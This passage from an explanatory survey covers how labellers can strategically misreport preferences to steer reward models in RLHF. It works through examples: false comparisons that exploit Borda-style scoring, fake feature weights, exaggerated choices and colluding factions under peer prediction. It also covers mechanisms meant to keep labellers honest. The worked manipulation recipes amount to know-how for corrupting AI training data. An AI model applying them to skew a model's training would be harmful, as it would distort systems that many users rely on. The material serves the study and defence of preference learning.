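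The assumption that the learner responds optimally is at least as doubtful. A lender that runs least squares on the submitted data does not correct for bias, so the false labels in the first table would work perfectly. In *The Model Selection Curse*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) show that standard statistical methods can reward misreporting even when the two sides want the same thing. They study a program that chooses an action for a person based on one characteristic the person reports and noisy data about other people. To avoid fitting noise, the program ignores the characteristic unless it seems to make a large difference.

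Suppose the ideal action is 6 for people with the characteristic and 5 for everyone else. The program has one observation of each group. Each observation is usually 1 too low but sometimes 3 too high, and these errors average out to zero. If the program requires a gap of at least 4, it uses the characteristic only when the observations are 9 for people with it and 4 for everyone else. In that case, someone with the characteristic who reports it gets an action of 9, which is 3 too high. Denying it leads to an action of 4, which is only 2 too low. In all other cases the report has no effect, so this person should lie. With symmetric noise, honesty would be optimal.

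Experts do not always behave as the theory predicts either. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) found in laboratory experiments that people revealed less as their interests diverged, but consistently more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave the expert's role to eight language models. Most stated the true value plus their bias instead of reporting a grade, so a receiver can subtract the bias to recover the true value. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers were within 0.002 of the true value plus the bias. The reasoning models often named a correct interval when the prompt told them how many grades to expect, so inability does not explain their usual behaviour.

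Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, prove that an expert that learns by trial and error never settles into the interval equilibrium. In their simulations, the expert's messages kept changing, yet both sides did better than in the best equilibrium. With a bias of 0.1, reports may therefore be more informative than the predicted two grades, although the experiments with people and language models support the prediction that a larger conflict makes reports less informative.

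In practice, experts may also have reasons not to misreport. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* considers experts who risk an audit, need effort to falsify information or dislike lying. A lender that can ask for payslips is in a stronger position than one that must rely on a borrower's word.

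## Annotators comparing chatbot answers

Companies train chatbots on large numbers of judgments from annotators, labellers who say which chatbot answer they find better. Nobody can check whether an annotator really prefers the chosen answer, whereas a lender can ask a borrower for payslips. Annotators may disagree about politics, tone or how cautious a chatbot should be, and a single model has to serve everyone. The main conflict is therefore among the labellers, as it was for the managers and their spam filter.

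### From choices to a policy

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) summarises along these lines:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one.
2. A program fits a reward model, which scores answers so that the ones people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
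3. Further training adjusts the chatbot's policy, meaning the way it responds to prompts, so that its answers earn high scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to that of the original model.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Under this formula, more consistent choices imply stronger feelings, so someone who picks the more polite answer 95% of the time seems to care more about politeness than someone who picks it 73% of the time.

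Conflicting views matter in the second step because the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, with no information about the person who compared them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college and asks them whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant, while the others gain 20. Mentioning the grant would benefit users by 3.2 points on average, but four out of five comparisons go against it, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone.

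They also measured the effect of conflicting criteria in a real dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harm comparisons and 25% for one trained on both. These annotators were following different instructions, not pursuing their own aims, but the reward model would pool genuine disagreements in the same way.

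### Counting wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. A chatbot answer's count is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

The program fits the scores by adjusting them until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small correction that stops the scores from growing without limit. So an answer with more wins gets a higher score. The theorem assumes that the annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

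Suppose Gita, Hugo and Iris each compare all pairs of four answers to a question about nuclear power. Answer A argues for it, B argues against it, C is vague and D is off topic. Gita and Hugo rank them A, B, C, D. Iris ranks them B, A, C, D.

| | Wins if all are honest | Wins if Iris misreports |
|---|---|---|
| A (in favour) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| B (against) | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| C (vague) | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
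| D (off topic) | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Iris needs only two false labels to put B on top. She claims to prefer both the vague answer and the off-topic answer to A. She has no reason to lie when comparing A with B, since she already prefers B. As with the spam filter, the false labels are on comparisons where all three annotators actually agree. Even with these labels in the data, a majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the reward model gives B the highest score.

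Iris has an incentive to misreport because the reward model must give A one score for all its comparisons, so a loss to the off-topic answer D also lowers A's score relative to B's. If a simple majority decided between A and B, her opinion of D would be irrelevant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from the theory of voting and do not test whether annotators act on it. They propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, which can show a company where its annotators disagree. A company that wants a cautious chatbot could then rank answers by the bottom of their ranges. In one version, this reduced the share of trick prompts for which the model preferred the harmful answer from 25% to 13%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points. Ranking answers this way does not remove the incentive to lie and may even strengthen it,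 because a few false objections could lower the bottom of an answer's range.

### Pretending to dislike something

Annotators rarely see every answer a chatbot might give, so a reward model has to generalise from features that answers share. Kleine Buening and colleagues study labellers whose true reward is a weighted sum of such features. They measure a policy by its welfare, the average of the labellers' true rewards.

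The paper's simplest example has two labellers and two possible answers. Suppose the features are technical detail and plain language. Jonas cares only about detail, so his weights are (1, 0). Kira cares only about plain language, so hers are (0, 1).

| | Answer *a* | Answer *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Plain language | 1/2 | 0 |
| Jonas's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Kira's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
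| True average | **1/2** | 3/8 |
| Jonas's reward according to his false report (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average according to the reports | 1/4 | **3/8** |

If both are honest, the best policy gives answer *a*. Jonas can change this by pretending to dislike plain language. The policy then gives answer *b*, which raises his reward from 1/2 to 3/4 but cuts Kira's from 1/2 to zero. True average welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

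Jonas reports his weights only through his choices. When two answers are equally detailed, he is indifferent and would honestly choose each about half the time. To report a weight of −1 on plainness, he chooses the plainer of two equally detailed answers only 27% of the time when it is one unit plainer. When the plainer answer is also slightly more detailed, he truly prefers it but sometimes has to reject it.

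The example applies to a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each labeller's reward separately and searches for the policy with the highest average. Unlike the standard reward model, which ignores who made each choice, it is designed for people with different preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to make the worst-off labeller as well off as possible. If Kira's true weights are (1/2, 1/2) and both labellers report honestly, MaxMin-RLHF chooses *a*, which gives each of them 1/2. Jonas's false report makes *a* look worthless to him, so the method switches to *b*. He again gets 3/4, while Kira drops to 3/8.

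### One labeller against ten

Jonas's lie reduces welfare by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which a single labeller destroys almost all of it. In a version with eleven labellers, ten care only about accuracy and the eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about emojis. The method accepts weights of up to 10.

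| | Accuracy | Product mentions | Emojis | True total reward | Total according to the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer *a* | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | **9.9** | 9.9 |
| Answer *b* | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | **10** |

The eleventh labeller prefers answer *b*, but its tiny advantage in product mentions could never outweigh the others' interest in accuracy. So this labeller pretends to put a weight of 10 on emojis by choosing the answer with more emojis almost every time. Answer *b* now appears slightly better overall. The total true reward falls from 9.9 to 0.01, and the eleventh labeller gains only 0.01. Reducing the number of product mentions further can bring the total true reward arbitrarily close to zero.

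The example depends on a labeller being able to claim a weight ten times stronger than anyone's true weight. A designer could prevent such claims by rescaling each labeller's weights to the same overall length. Answer *b* would then have a reported total of 1, far below the 9.9 of answer *a*. But rescaling would not stop Jonas, whose false weights would shrink to about (0.71, −0.71). Answer *b* would still win with a reported average of 0.265 against 0.25.

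### Why honesty can cost almost all the welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method with *k* labellers can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. For ten labellers, this is 10%. A higher share is better, whereas the approximation ratios for classifiers are based on errors, so lower ratios are better.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, so labellers can rank the answers in any order. Each labeller gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer, slightly less from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if at least three answers can win. If the other nine of ten labellers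 most prefer the dictator's second choice and get almost nothing from the dictator's favourite, the policy achieves about a tenth of the possible welfare.

A lottery does not help, as a case with three labellers illustrates.

| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Answer C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Answer D | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

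Answer D is an excellent compromise, but a random dictator never chooses it. A rule that took account of everyone's high reward from D would give people a reason to understate that reward in other cases. With only labellers 1 and 2, for example, labeller 1 could claim to get nothing from D. D's reported average would fall to 0.495, leaving A and B tied for first place with 0.5. Labeller 1 would gain if the tie-break favoured A, and if it favoured B, labeller 2 could gain from the same lie. A strategyproof lottery may also include rules that choose between two fixed answers, one of which could happen to be D. The full proof deals with this possibility by adding so many possible compromises that the two fixed answers would almost never include the right one.

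For the spam filter, by contrast, a random dictator made less than three times the minimum number of errors, because the managers all labelled the same messages. This limit does not apply to chatbot answers. Labeller 1 is almost indifferent between A and D, while the other two strongly prefer one to the other.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption about which policies are possible. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of weights that makes a labeller's observed choices most probable.

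1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the reported weights.
3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median weight for each feature. This gives a set of possible medians.
4. Judge each policy by its lowest reward over all these medians, and choose the policy that does best.

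The median limits how much one person can shift the result, as it did when the shop managers rated a coat. The pessimism in the last step keeps the policy from relying on features that the comparisons provide little information about.

A median for each feature is not enough. Suppose Jonas now also cares somewhat about plain language, and a third labeller, Lars, joins him and Kira. The chatbot can still give only answer *a* or answer *b*. With plenty of data, the algorithm estimates the reported weights almost exactly.

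| | Weight on detail | Weight on plain language | Reward from *a* | Reward from *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Kira | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lars | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Median, all honest | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.50** | 0.45 |
| Median if Jonas hides his interest in plain language | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | **0.45** |

Jonas prefers *b* and gets it by reporting a weight of zero on plain language. This lie helps him because it changes how much he gets of another feature. Average welfare drops from 0.50 to 0.40.

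The additional assumption removes this connection. It requires that the policies can reach every combination of feature levels within fixed limits, on average over all prompts. The possible combinations therefore form a rectangle, or a "hyperrectangle" if there are more than two features. The chatbot could then give an answer with 3/4 detail and 1/2 plain language, which all three labellers would like at least as much as either *a* or *b*.

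Under this assumption, the best policy turns each feature up as far as possible if its median weight is positive, and down as far as possible if it is negative. This amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A false report can only help the other side, so annotators never gain by misreporting if the algorithm has the exact reported weights.

This assumption is very restrictive. Labellers may still disagree about whether they want more or less of a feature, but the chatbot never has to trade one feature for another, which removes the conflict that gave Jonas a reason to lie. Real answers involve many such trade-offs. A short answer leaves out details, and the reward models trained on Anthropic's data had to balance helpfulness against harm for the same trick prompts.

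### How strong the guarantee is

The algorithm has to estimate weights from a limited number of comparisons, so the guarantee is only approximate. An error in estimating a weight near zero can flip its sign, and a labeller may gain by overstating the weight to prevent this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from any misreport is at most about

constant × κ × √(*d*/*n*)

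where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller. Quadrupling the comparisons thus halves the possible gain. The factor κ is larger if the comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviour less well. They must cover all possible policies and not just the best one, because a false report could steer the chatbot towards any of them. Labellers cannot manipulate κ, since it depends on which answers they see and not on which they choose.

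The shortfall from the best possible welfare is at most about

constant × √(*d*/*k*) + constant × *k* × √(*d*/*n*)

with a further factor in the second term for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average, and the second reflects errors in the estimates. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each one has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, which means eight times as many comparisons in total.

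The first term seems too optimistic. It relies on the median of the labellers' weights approaching their average as the number of labellers grows. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but the proof in the March 2025 version of the paper applies it to a much wider class of distributions. As a counterexample, suppose 80% of users put a weight of −1 on information about the Pell Grant and 20% put a weight of +20. The average is 3.2, but the median stays at −1 however many people take part. The chatbot would leave out the grant even with unlimited data, and the welfare loss would not shrink.

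No alternative to the median would solve this problem while keeping everyone honest. As with the strike committee, the low-income students could get their way only under a rule that responds to how strongly people feel, and such a rule gives everyone a reason to exaggerate.

In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the algorithm converges to the best policy as long as the comparisons cover enough policies. The evidence for the algorithm is mathematical, so it cannot show how well the rectangle assumption fits a real chatbot. Paying labellers is another way to encourage honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think it is often impractical.

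### Choices that reveal only a direction

A more favourable result for ordinary RLHF followed in August 2026. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a single reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons. They prove that, under certain conditions, this method approaches a strategyproof rule when labellers can misstate which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

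The model makes three main assumptions. First, each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as before. Second, each question offers a choice between two answers and occurs as often in training as it will in use. Third, the chatbot chooses each answer with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it sometimes gives the answer with the lower score.

Let α be the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair. When the reward model fits the comparisons as well as it can, the following averages over all pairs are equal:

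average of (chatbot's probability of the first answer × α) = average of (labellers' frequency of choosing it × α)

A person's total reward is a weighted sum of features, so it depends on the chatbot's probabilities only through the left side of the equation, which equals the right side. Everyone is therefore as well off, on average, as if the company picked a labeller at random for each question and gave the answer that labeller would choose.

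Suppose each labeller always chooses the answer they prefer. A false choice would matter only if the lottery drew that labeller for that question, and the labeller would then get the answer they like less, so nobody can gain by lying. If all labellers have the same share of the comparisons for every question, the rule is equivalent to a random dictator, though the company needs only one ordinary model and never holds a draw.

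The result changes if choices also show how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. Suppose Jonas and Kira again have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and choose between *a* and *b* many times.

| | Chance that the chatbot gives *a* | Jonas's average reward | Kira's average reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities | 53% | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Jonas always chooses *b* | 31% | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
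| Jonas always chooses *b*, Kira always *a* | 50% | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

In the first row, Jonas chooses *b* only 56% of the time because his preference for it is weak. By always choosing it, he appears to have a much stronger preference and gains at Kira's expense. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that annotators in this setting always benefit from overstating their preferences, and always benefit slightly more from exaggerating further. In the last row, Kira also exaggerates, and neither can go any further. The chatbot now behaves like a random dictator. The strike committee also reached the result of a strategyproof rule once everyone exaggerated as much as possible.

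### Why both results can be true

The two papers partly disagree about what counts as honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues define honest labellers as those who choose according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so Jonas misreports if he always picks *b*. But he sincerely prefers *b*, so each of his labels is true in the ordinary sense. If annotators understand their task as choosing the better answer each time, they can use their full influence without stating a false preference. If they also had to rate how much better the answer is, they could exaggerate that too.

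But restricting labels to which answer is better does not prevent strategic misreporting. Iris never overstated the strength of a preference, yet she got her favourite answer the highest score by misreporting which answer she preferred in two comparisons. This worked because the chatbot always gave the answer with the highest score. If it instead chose between pairs of answers with the fitted probabilities, her false labels might still make it choose B over A more often. But they would also make it choose C and D over A more often, and the theorem implies that she would lose more from this than she gained.

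A real chatbot probably falls between these two cases. The penalty for drifting from the original model stops it from always giving the top-scoring answer, but a weaker penalty brings it closer to doing so. The favourable result should therefore apply better to chatbots whose answers remain varied than to those trained hard to maximise reward. The result also requires decisive annotators. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the gap to the strategyproof rule shrinks exponentially as people become more consistent, but it can stay large if they are nearly indifferent about many pairs.

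This is also consistent with the warning about lost welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictator can lose almost all the possible welfare in the worst case, when a few people care a great deal about something that most people mildly oppose. The Pell Grant fits this pattern. A chatbot that follows a randomly chosen user would mention the grant in 20% of cases, for an average benefit of 0.64 points. Always mentioning it would give 3.2 points, and following a majority vote would give none.

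Such cases may be uncommon. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from four datasets of real choices, on kidney allocation, food donations, dilemmas for self-driving cars and answers from language models. In all four, the random dictator lost only a limited part of the best possible average welfare, and it lost less where people agreed more. But in the language model dataset, which had 2,387 annotators, both the random dictator and ordinary RLHF left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The calculations treated the recorded choices as sincere and described the answers with only 15 features, so they estimate how much welfare a strategyproof rule would lose, but not how often annotators try to manipulate a chatbot.

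## Labellers whose pay or influence depends on their answers

Projected majority and similar rules keep labellers honest without payments, but they lose some accuracy or welfare. Most labellers are paid anyway, so a company could try to set pay so that honest labels earn them more than misreported ones. How much this costs depends on what a labeller stands to gain from the result.

Suppose Mona, a nutritionist who also sells food supplements, labels health claims for a website's filter. She thinks one claim is misleading, but she would earn $500 more if the filter let it through. The filter follows the majority of the labels, and Mona thinks there is a 1/50 chance that hers will be pivotal. A false label is therefore worth $500 × 1/50 = $10 to her on average, and an honest one has to pay at least $10 more than a false one. In general:

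extra pay for the true label ≥ value of the result × probability of being pivotal

A teaching assistant who voted in person on the strike had no reason to lie about a single yes-or-no label, but Mona has a reason to lie because the result she wants contradicts her true label.

The table shows how the price changes if each of the other labels is equally likely to go either way. Mona is pivotal if the other labels are tied. The last column assumes that the company can't tell who has a stake and so offers everyone the same terms.

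| Other labellers | Chance of a tie | Extra pay for a $500 stake | Extra pay for a $5,000 stake | Total for all, $500 stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | $123 | $1,230 | $1,350 |
| 100 | 8.0% | $40 | $398 | $4,020 |
| 1,600 | 2.0% | $10 | $100 | $16,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | $4 | $40 | $40,000 |

Adding labellers reduces the amount needed to keep each one honest but raises the total. These amounts are for a single claim, and they fall quickly if the vote is unlikely to be close. If Mona expects 60% of the others to call the claim misleading, the chance of a tie among 100 of them is only 1%, so $5 is enough. With 1,600 others, the chance of a tie is practically zero. Honest labels therefore cost the most on inputs that divide people most evenly.

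### Small lies about numbers

Numerical labels are harder to protect because a labeller can lie a little. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) considers a city that asks experts how likely a flood is before it decides how much to spend on barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company may overstate the risk.

Suppose the city averages the estimates of 50 experts, and the scientist would gain $500 if that average rose from 0 to 100%. Raising their own estimate by the same amount would then bring them $10. The city waits to see whether a flood happens and pays each expert $100 × (1 − squared error). An expert with no stake in the barriers would earn most on average by reporting honestly. But if the scientist overstates the probability by *x*, they lose an expected $100 × *x*² in pay and gain $10 × *x* from the barriers. They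 therefore do best by overstating it by 0.05, or five percentage points. Raising the maximum payment to $1,000 reduces this to half a point, but no finite payment reduces it to zero, because the gain from a small enough lie always exceeds the expected loss.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove this for every decision that depends on the reports. For an average like this one, the distortion grows with the experts' total stake divided by the budget and shrinks as the number of experts increases. Outside bribes are easier to counter than personal interests, because a large enough budget makes bribing the experts unprofitable.

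The city can pay for accuracy because it eventually learns whether there was a flood. The website may never learn whether Mona's label was honest, so it has to base her pay on something else.

### Charging people for their effect on others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which could also have kept the shop managers honest, makes people pay for the effect of their reports on everyone else. Suppose the website has to choose between a lenient and a strict filter for health claims. It proceeds in three steps:

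1. Everyone reports how much each filter is worth to them.
2. The website chooses the filter with the highest total.
3. For each person, it works out which filter would have won without that person's report. If the winner would have been different, the person pays the amount that the others lose through the change.

| | Value of lenient filter | Value of strict filter | Charge if all are honest |
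|---|---|---|---|
| Mona | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Nils | $0 | $300 | $100 |
| Olga | $0 | $400 | $200 |

The strict filter wins by $700 to $500. Without Nils, the lenient filter would have won by $500 to $400, so he pays the $100 difference. Mona could get the lenient filter by claiming it is worth $800 to her, but she would then pay $700, the amount the others lose, for a result worth $500 to her. Changing the result is profitable only for someone who gains more from it than the others lose. VCG is therefore strategyproof and picks the result with the highest total value, as long as people care about money and the result in the way the calculation assumes.

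Few annotators could say what a filter is worth to them in dollars. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) use the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate these values from each person's choices between pairs of options, which are selected to be as informative as possible. They then apply VCG to the estimates. The method assumes that a person's costs are a weighted sum of known features and that the planner knows how consistently people choose.

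With *K* comparisons per person and *d* features, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to *d*/√*K*, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this maximum. Landolt and colleagues simulated an electricity market in which households shift their heating to help the grid. After 1,000 comparisons, the best of the four lies they tested gained a household at most $0.03, compared with $0.22 when households were paid the costs they appeared to have. Unlike the median for chatbot features, this method does not need the rectangle assumption, because money compensates for trade-offs between features.

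The charges are hard to collect. A company can hardly bill an annotator it hired for $700, and minimum-wage laws often limit what an employer may take back. Refunding the charges would not work either, because annotators who expect their money back have no reason to be honest. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG payments generally do not balance.

Factions are a more serious problem when views conflict. Suppose the strict filter is worth only $50 each to Nils and Olga, but both claim it is worth $1,000. The filter wins, and because either claim alone would beat Mona's $500, neither Nils nor Olga has changed the result and neither pays anything. Together they gain $100, while Mona loses $500.

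### Paying for agreement with peers

Peer prediction compares a person's label with other people's labels for the same input. A simple bonus for agreement would push anyone who expects to be in the minority towards the more common answer. Peer prediction reduces this pressure by giving more credit for a match on the less common label. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original scheme in 2005. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version with 100 people.

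Applied to health claims, their numbers mean that labellers find two thirds of the claims fine and the rest misleading. Someone who finds a claim fine expects 80% of the others to agree, and someone who finds it misleading expects 60% to agree. The website knows these figures and compares each label with every other label, using this table:

| Own label | Points if the other label is "fine" | Points if the other label is "misleading" |
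|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Misleading | 0.28 | 0.68 |

Matching the other label earns 0.96 points more than not matching it if that label is "misleading", and 0.64 points more if it is "fine".

Mona finds the claim misleading. If she says so, she expects 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52 points. If she says "fine", she expects 0.4 × 0.92 − 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.20. Someone who finds the claim fine also expects 0.32 points more from answering honestly.

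To outweigh the $10 that Mona expects to gain from lying, each point has to be worth about $31. Honest labellers earn 0.63 points on average, so getting 100 people to label one claim would cost almost $2,000. This calculation already goes beyond the usual theory. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that work on peer prediction assumes people care only about the payment and not about how anyone uses their answers. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer-prediction model that accounts for stakes beyond the payment.

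The guarantee is also weaker than strategyproofness. Honesty is best only if the others are honest and everyone has the same expectations about how labels correlate. Suppose Mona finds the claim misleading but expects only 20% of the others to agree. She can expect to earn 0.36 points for the honest label and 0.68 for the false one. With these payments, she should report "misleading" only if she expects at least 40% of the others to do the same. The scheme therefore pays people to hide views they know are unusual, even if they have no stake in the filter.

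*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It calls the assumption that participants share expectations the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, and proves that the method can do without this assumption when the pool of participants is large and diverse.

### A bonus for surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, deals with minority views by asking for a prediction too. Each person gives an answer and estimates how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is

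log(actual share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of labellers call a claim misleading but the average prediction was 20%. That answer scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while "fine", with an actual share of 70% and a predicted share of 80%, scores −0.13.

This works because people's own opinions affect their estimates. Someone who finds the claim misleading takes this as a sign that others will too, and so expects the rest of the group to underestimate how common that opinion is. Prelec proves that honest answers maximise the expected score, even for people who believe they are in the minority. The company does not need to know people's expectations in advance, but the proof still requires that everyone started with the same expectations, that the group is large and that the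 others answer honestly.

A faction can make this score reward false labels. If half of the 30 people in 100 who find the claim misleading secretly agree to call it fine, without changing their predictions, the share of "fine" rises to 85%. That is above the predicted 80%, so the false label now scores 0.06 and the true one −0.29.

### Factions that agree on a false label

Han and colleagues calculate how large a faction has to be for its members to gain by coordinating their reports under the peer-prediction payments above. If 40 of the 100 labellers agree in advance to report "fine" whatever they see, each earns about 0.68 points on average instead of 0.63. By their formula, 28 people are enough to gain from such an agreement, although they give the number as 27 in their worked example.

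With 40 people in the faction, labellers who find the claim misleading earn more by lying, since they get about 0.49 points for saying "fine" and 0.42 for saying "misleading". This also applies to labellers outside the faction, if they know about it. Mona would now have a reason to lie even without her $500 stake. Supplement sellers would have an obvious reason to organise such a faction, and the website's payments would give them another.

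*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) gives a more optimistic figure for a related scheme, in which people submit whole classifiers. It proves that it is still in a participant's interest to be honest while fewer than half of the participants manipulate, provided that the others' classifiers are as accurate as possible. In the example with health claims, the limit is about a third.

If all the labellers conspire, the company may have no way to notice. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) studies payment schemes designed without advance knowledge of people's expectations. In a large class of these schemes, honesty can never pay more than certain agreements to swap the labels, so that everyone says "fine" for "misleading" and the reverse. The pattern of agreement is the same in both cases, so only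 someone who looked at the claims themselves could tell the difference.

### Influence that depends on past accuracy

A company can also reward honesty with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, prefer this to payments, which they consider complicated to bill. Their scheme repeats the following steps, for example every week:

1. Each labeller sees pairs of chatbot answers and reports the probability that the first is better. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.
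2. The company trains the chatbot on the weighted average of the reports.
3. It later finds out which answer was better and multiplies each labeller's weight by 1 − α × (average squared error), where α sets how strongly errors count.

When a labeller's weight falls with squared error, an honest report preserves the most weight on average. A labeller who believes the probability is 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, compared with 0.33 from reporting 0.9. Other formulas can reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, describe a cruder rule that gives a weight of 1 for an absolute error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the same labeller would expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

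They also prove that the weighted average does almost as well as the most accurate labeller in the long run. With *N* labellers and *T* rounds, the total extra squared error is at most 3 × √(*T* × ln *N* / 2). For five labellers, the bound is 0.12 per round over 500 rounds and 0.012 over 50,000.

The proof that labellers are honest assumes that they want as much weight as possible, whatever they use it for. This goal changes which rules keep them honest. In the 2024 paper, even the median fails, because each labeller wants the company to pick their report. The median gave the shop managers no reason to lie because they cared about the rating itself.

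Someone like Mona wants weight only as a means to a particular result, and can give some of it up to get that result. With 100 labellers, 100 rounds and 50 comparisons per round, the recommended α is about 0.2. A completely false report on one comparison then reduces the labeller's weight by at most 0.4%, and in the last round the loss has no later effect. A patient labeller could build up influence with hundreds of honest reports on questions they don't care about, then use it on the one they do.

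The scheme also needs a correct answer to compare reports with. In the 2024 paper, this comes from customers' experience with the chatbot, so labellers are rewarded for predicting what customers will like, which may differ from what the labellers think is right. The 2026 paper uses questions about physical facts that sensors can check later, such as whether a road was congested. In that paper, Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack such verification. If a company treats the majority's label as correct, labellers can gain more weight for their reports by following the majority.

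When a question has no correct answer, scoring labellers for reliability partly decides whose opinions count. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, which changed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent answers may well deserve less weight, but this result shows that such filtering is not neutral. Weighting labellers by accuracy can concentrate influence much more. In a 2026 simulation with five labellers, the most accurate one ended up with over 90% of the weight. This is desirable for traffic reports, but on a political question it would effectively let one labeller decide the answer.

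### Labellers who want to save effort

Many paid labellers have no stake in the result and simply want to finish sooner. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do the work. One told Cox they "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which hires such contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it catches doing this. The accounts come from a few anonymous contractors, so they do not show how common the practice is.

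A labeller who copies a chatbot's answer passes on whatever opinion the chatbot gives, while Mona would read the claim carefully and choose her false label for its effect. The effort saved is worth a few cents or dollars per label, so a moderate bonus for careful work can outweigh it. Outweighing a labeller's stake in the result may take a far larger bonus.

Peer prediction does not reliably reward effort, since people who all copy the same chatbot agree closely. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that when people have more than one source of information, honest and careful work may pay them less than agreeing on something uninformative. Checking some answers against the truth, without peer prediction, can require fewer checks than combining the two.

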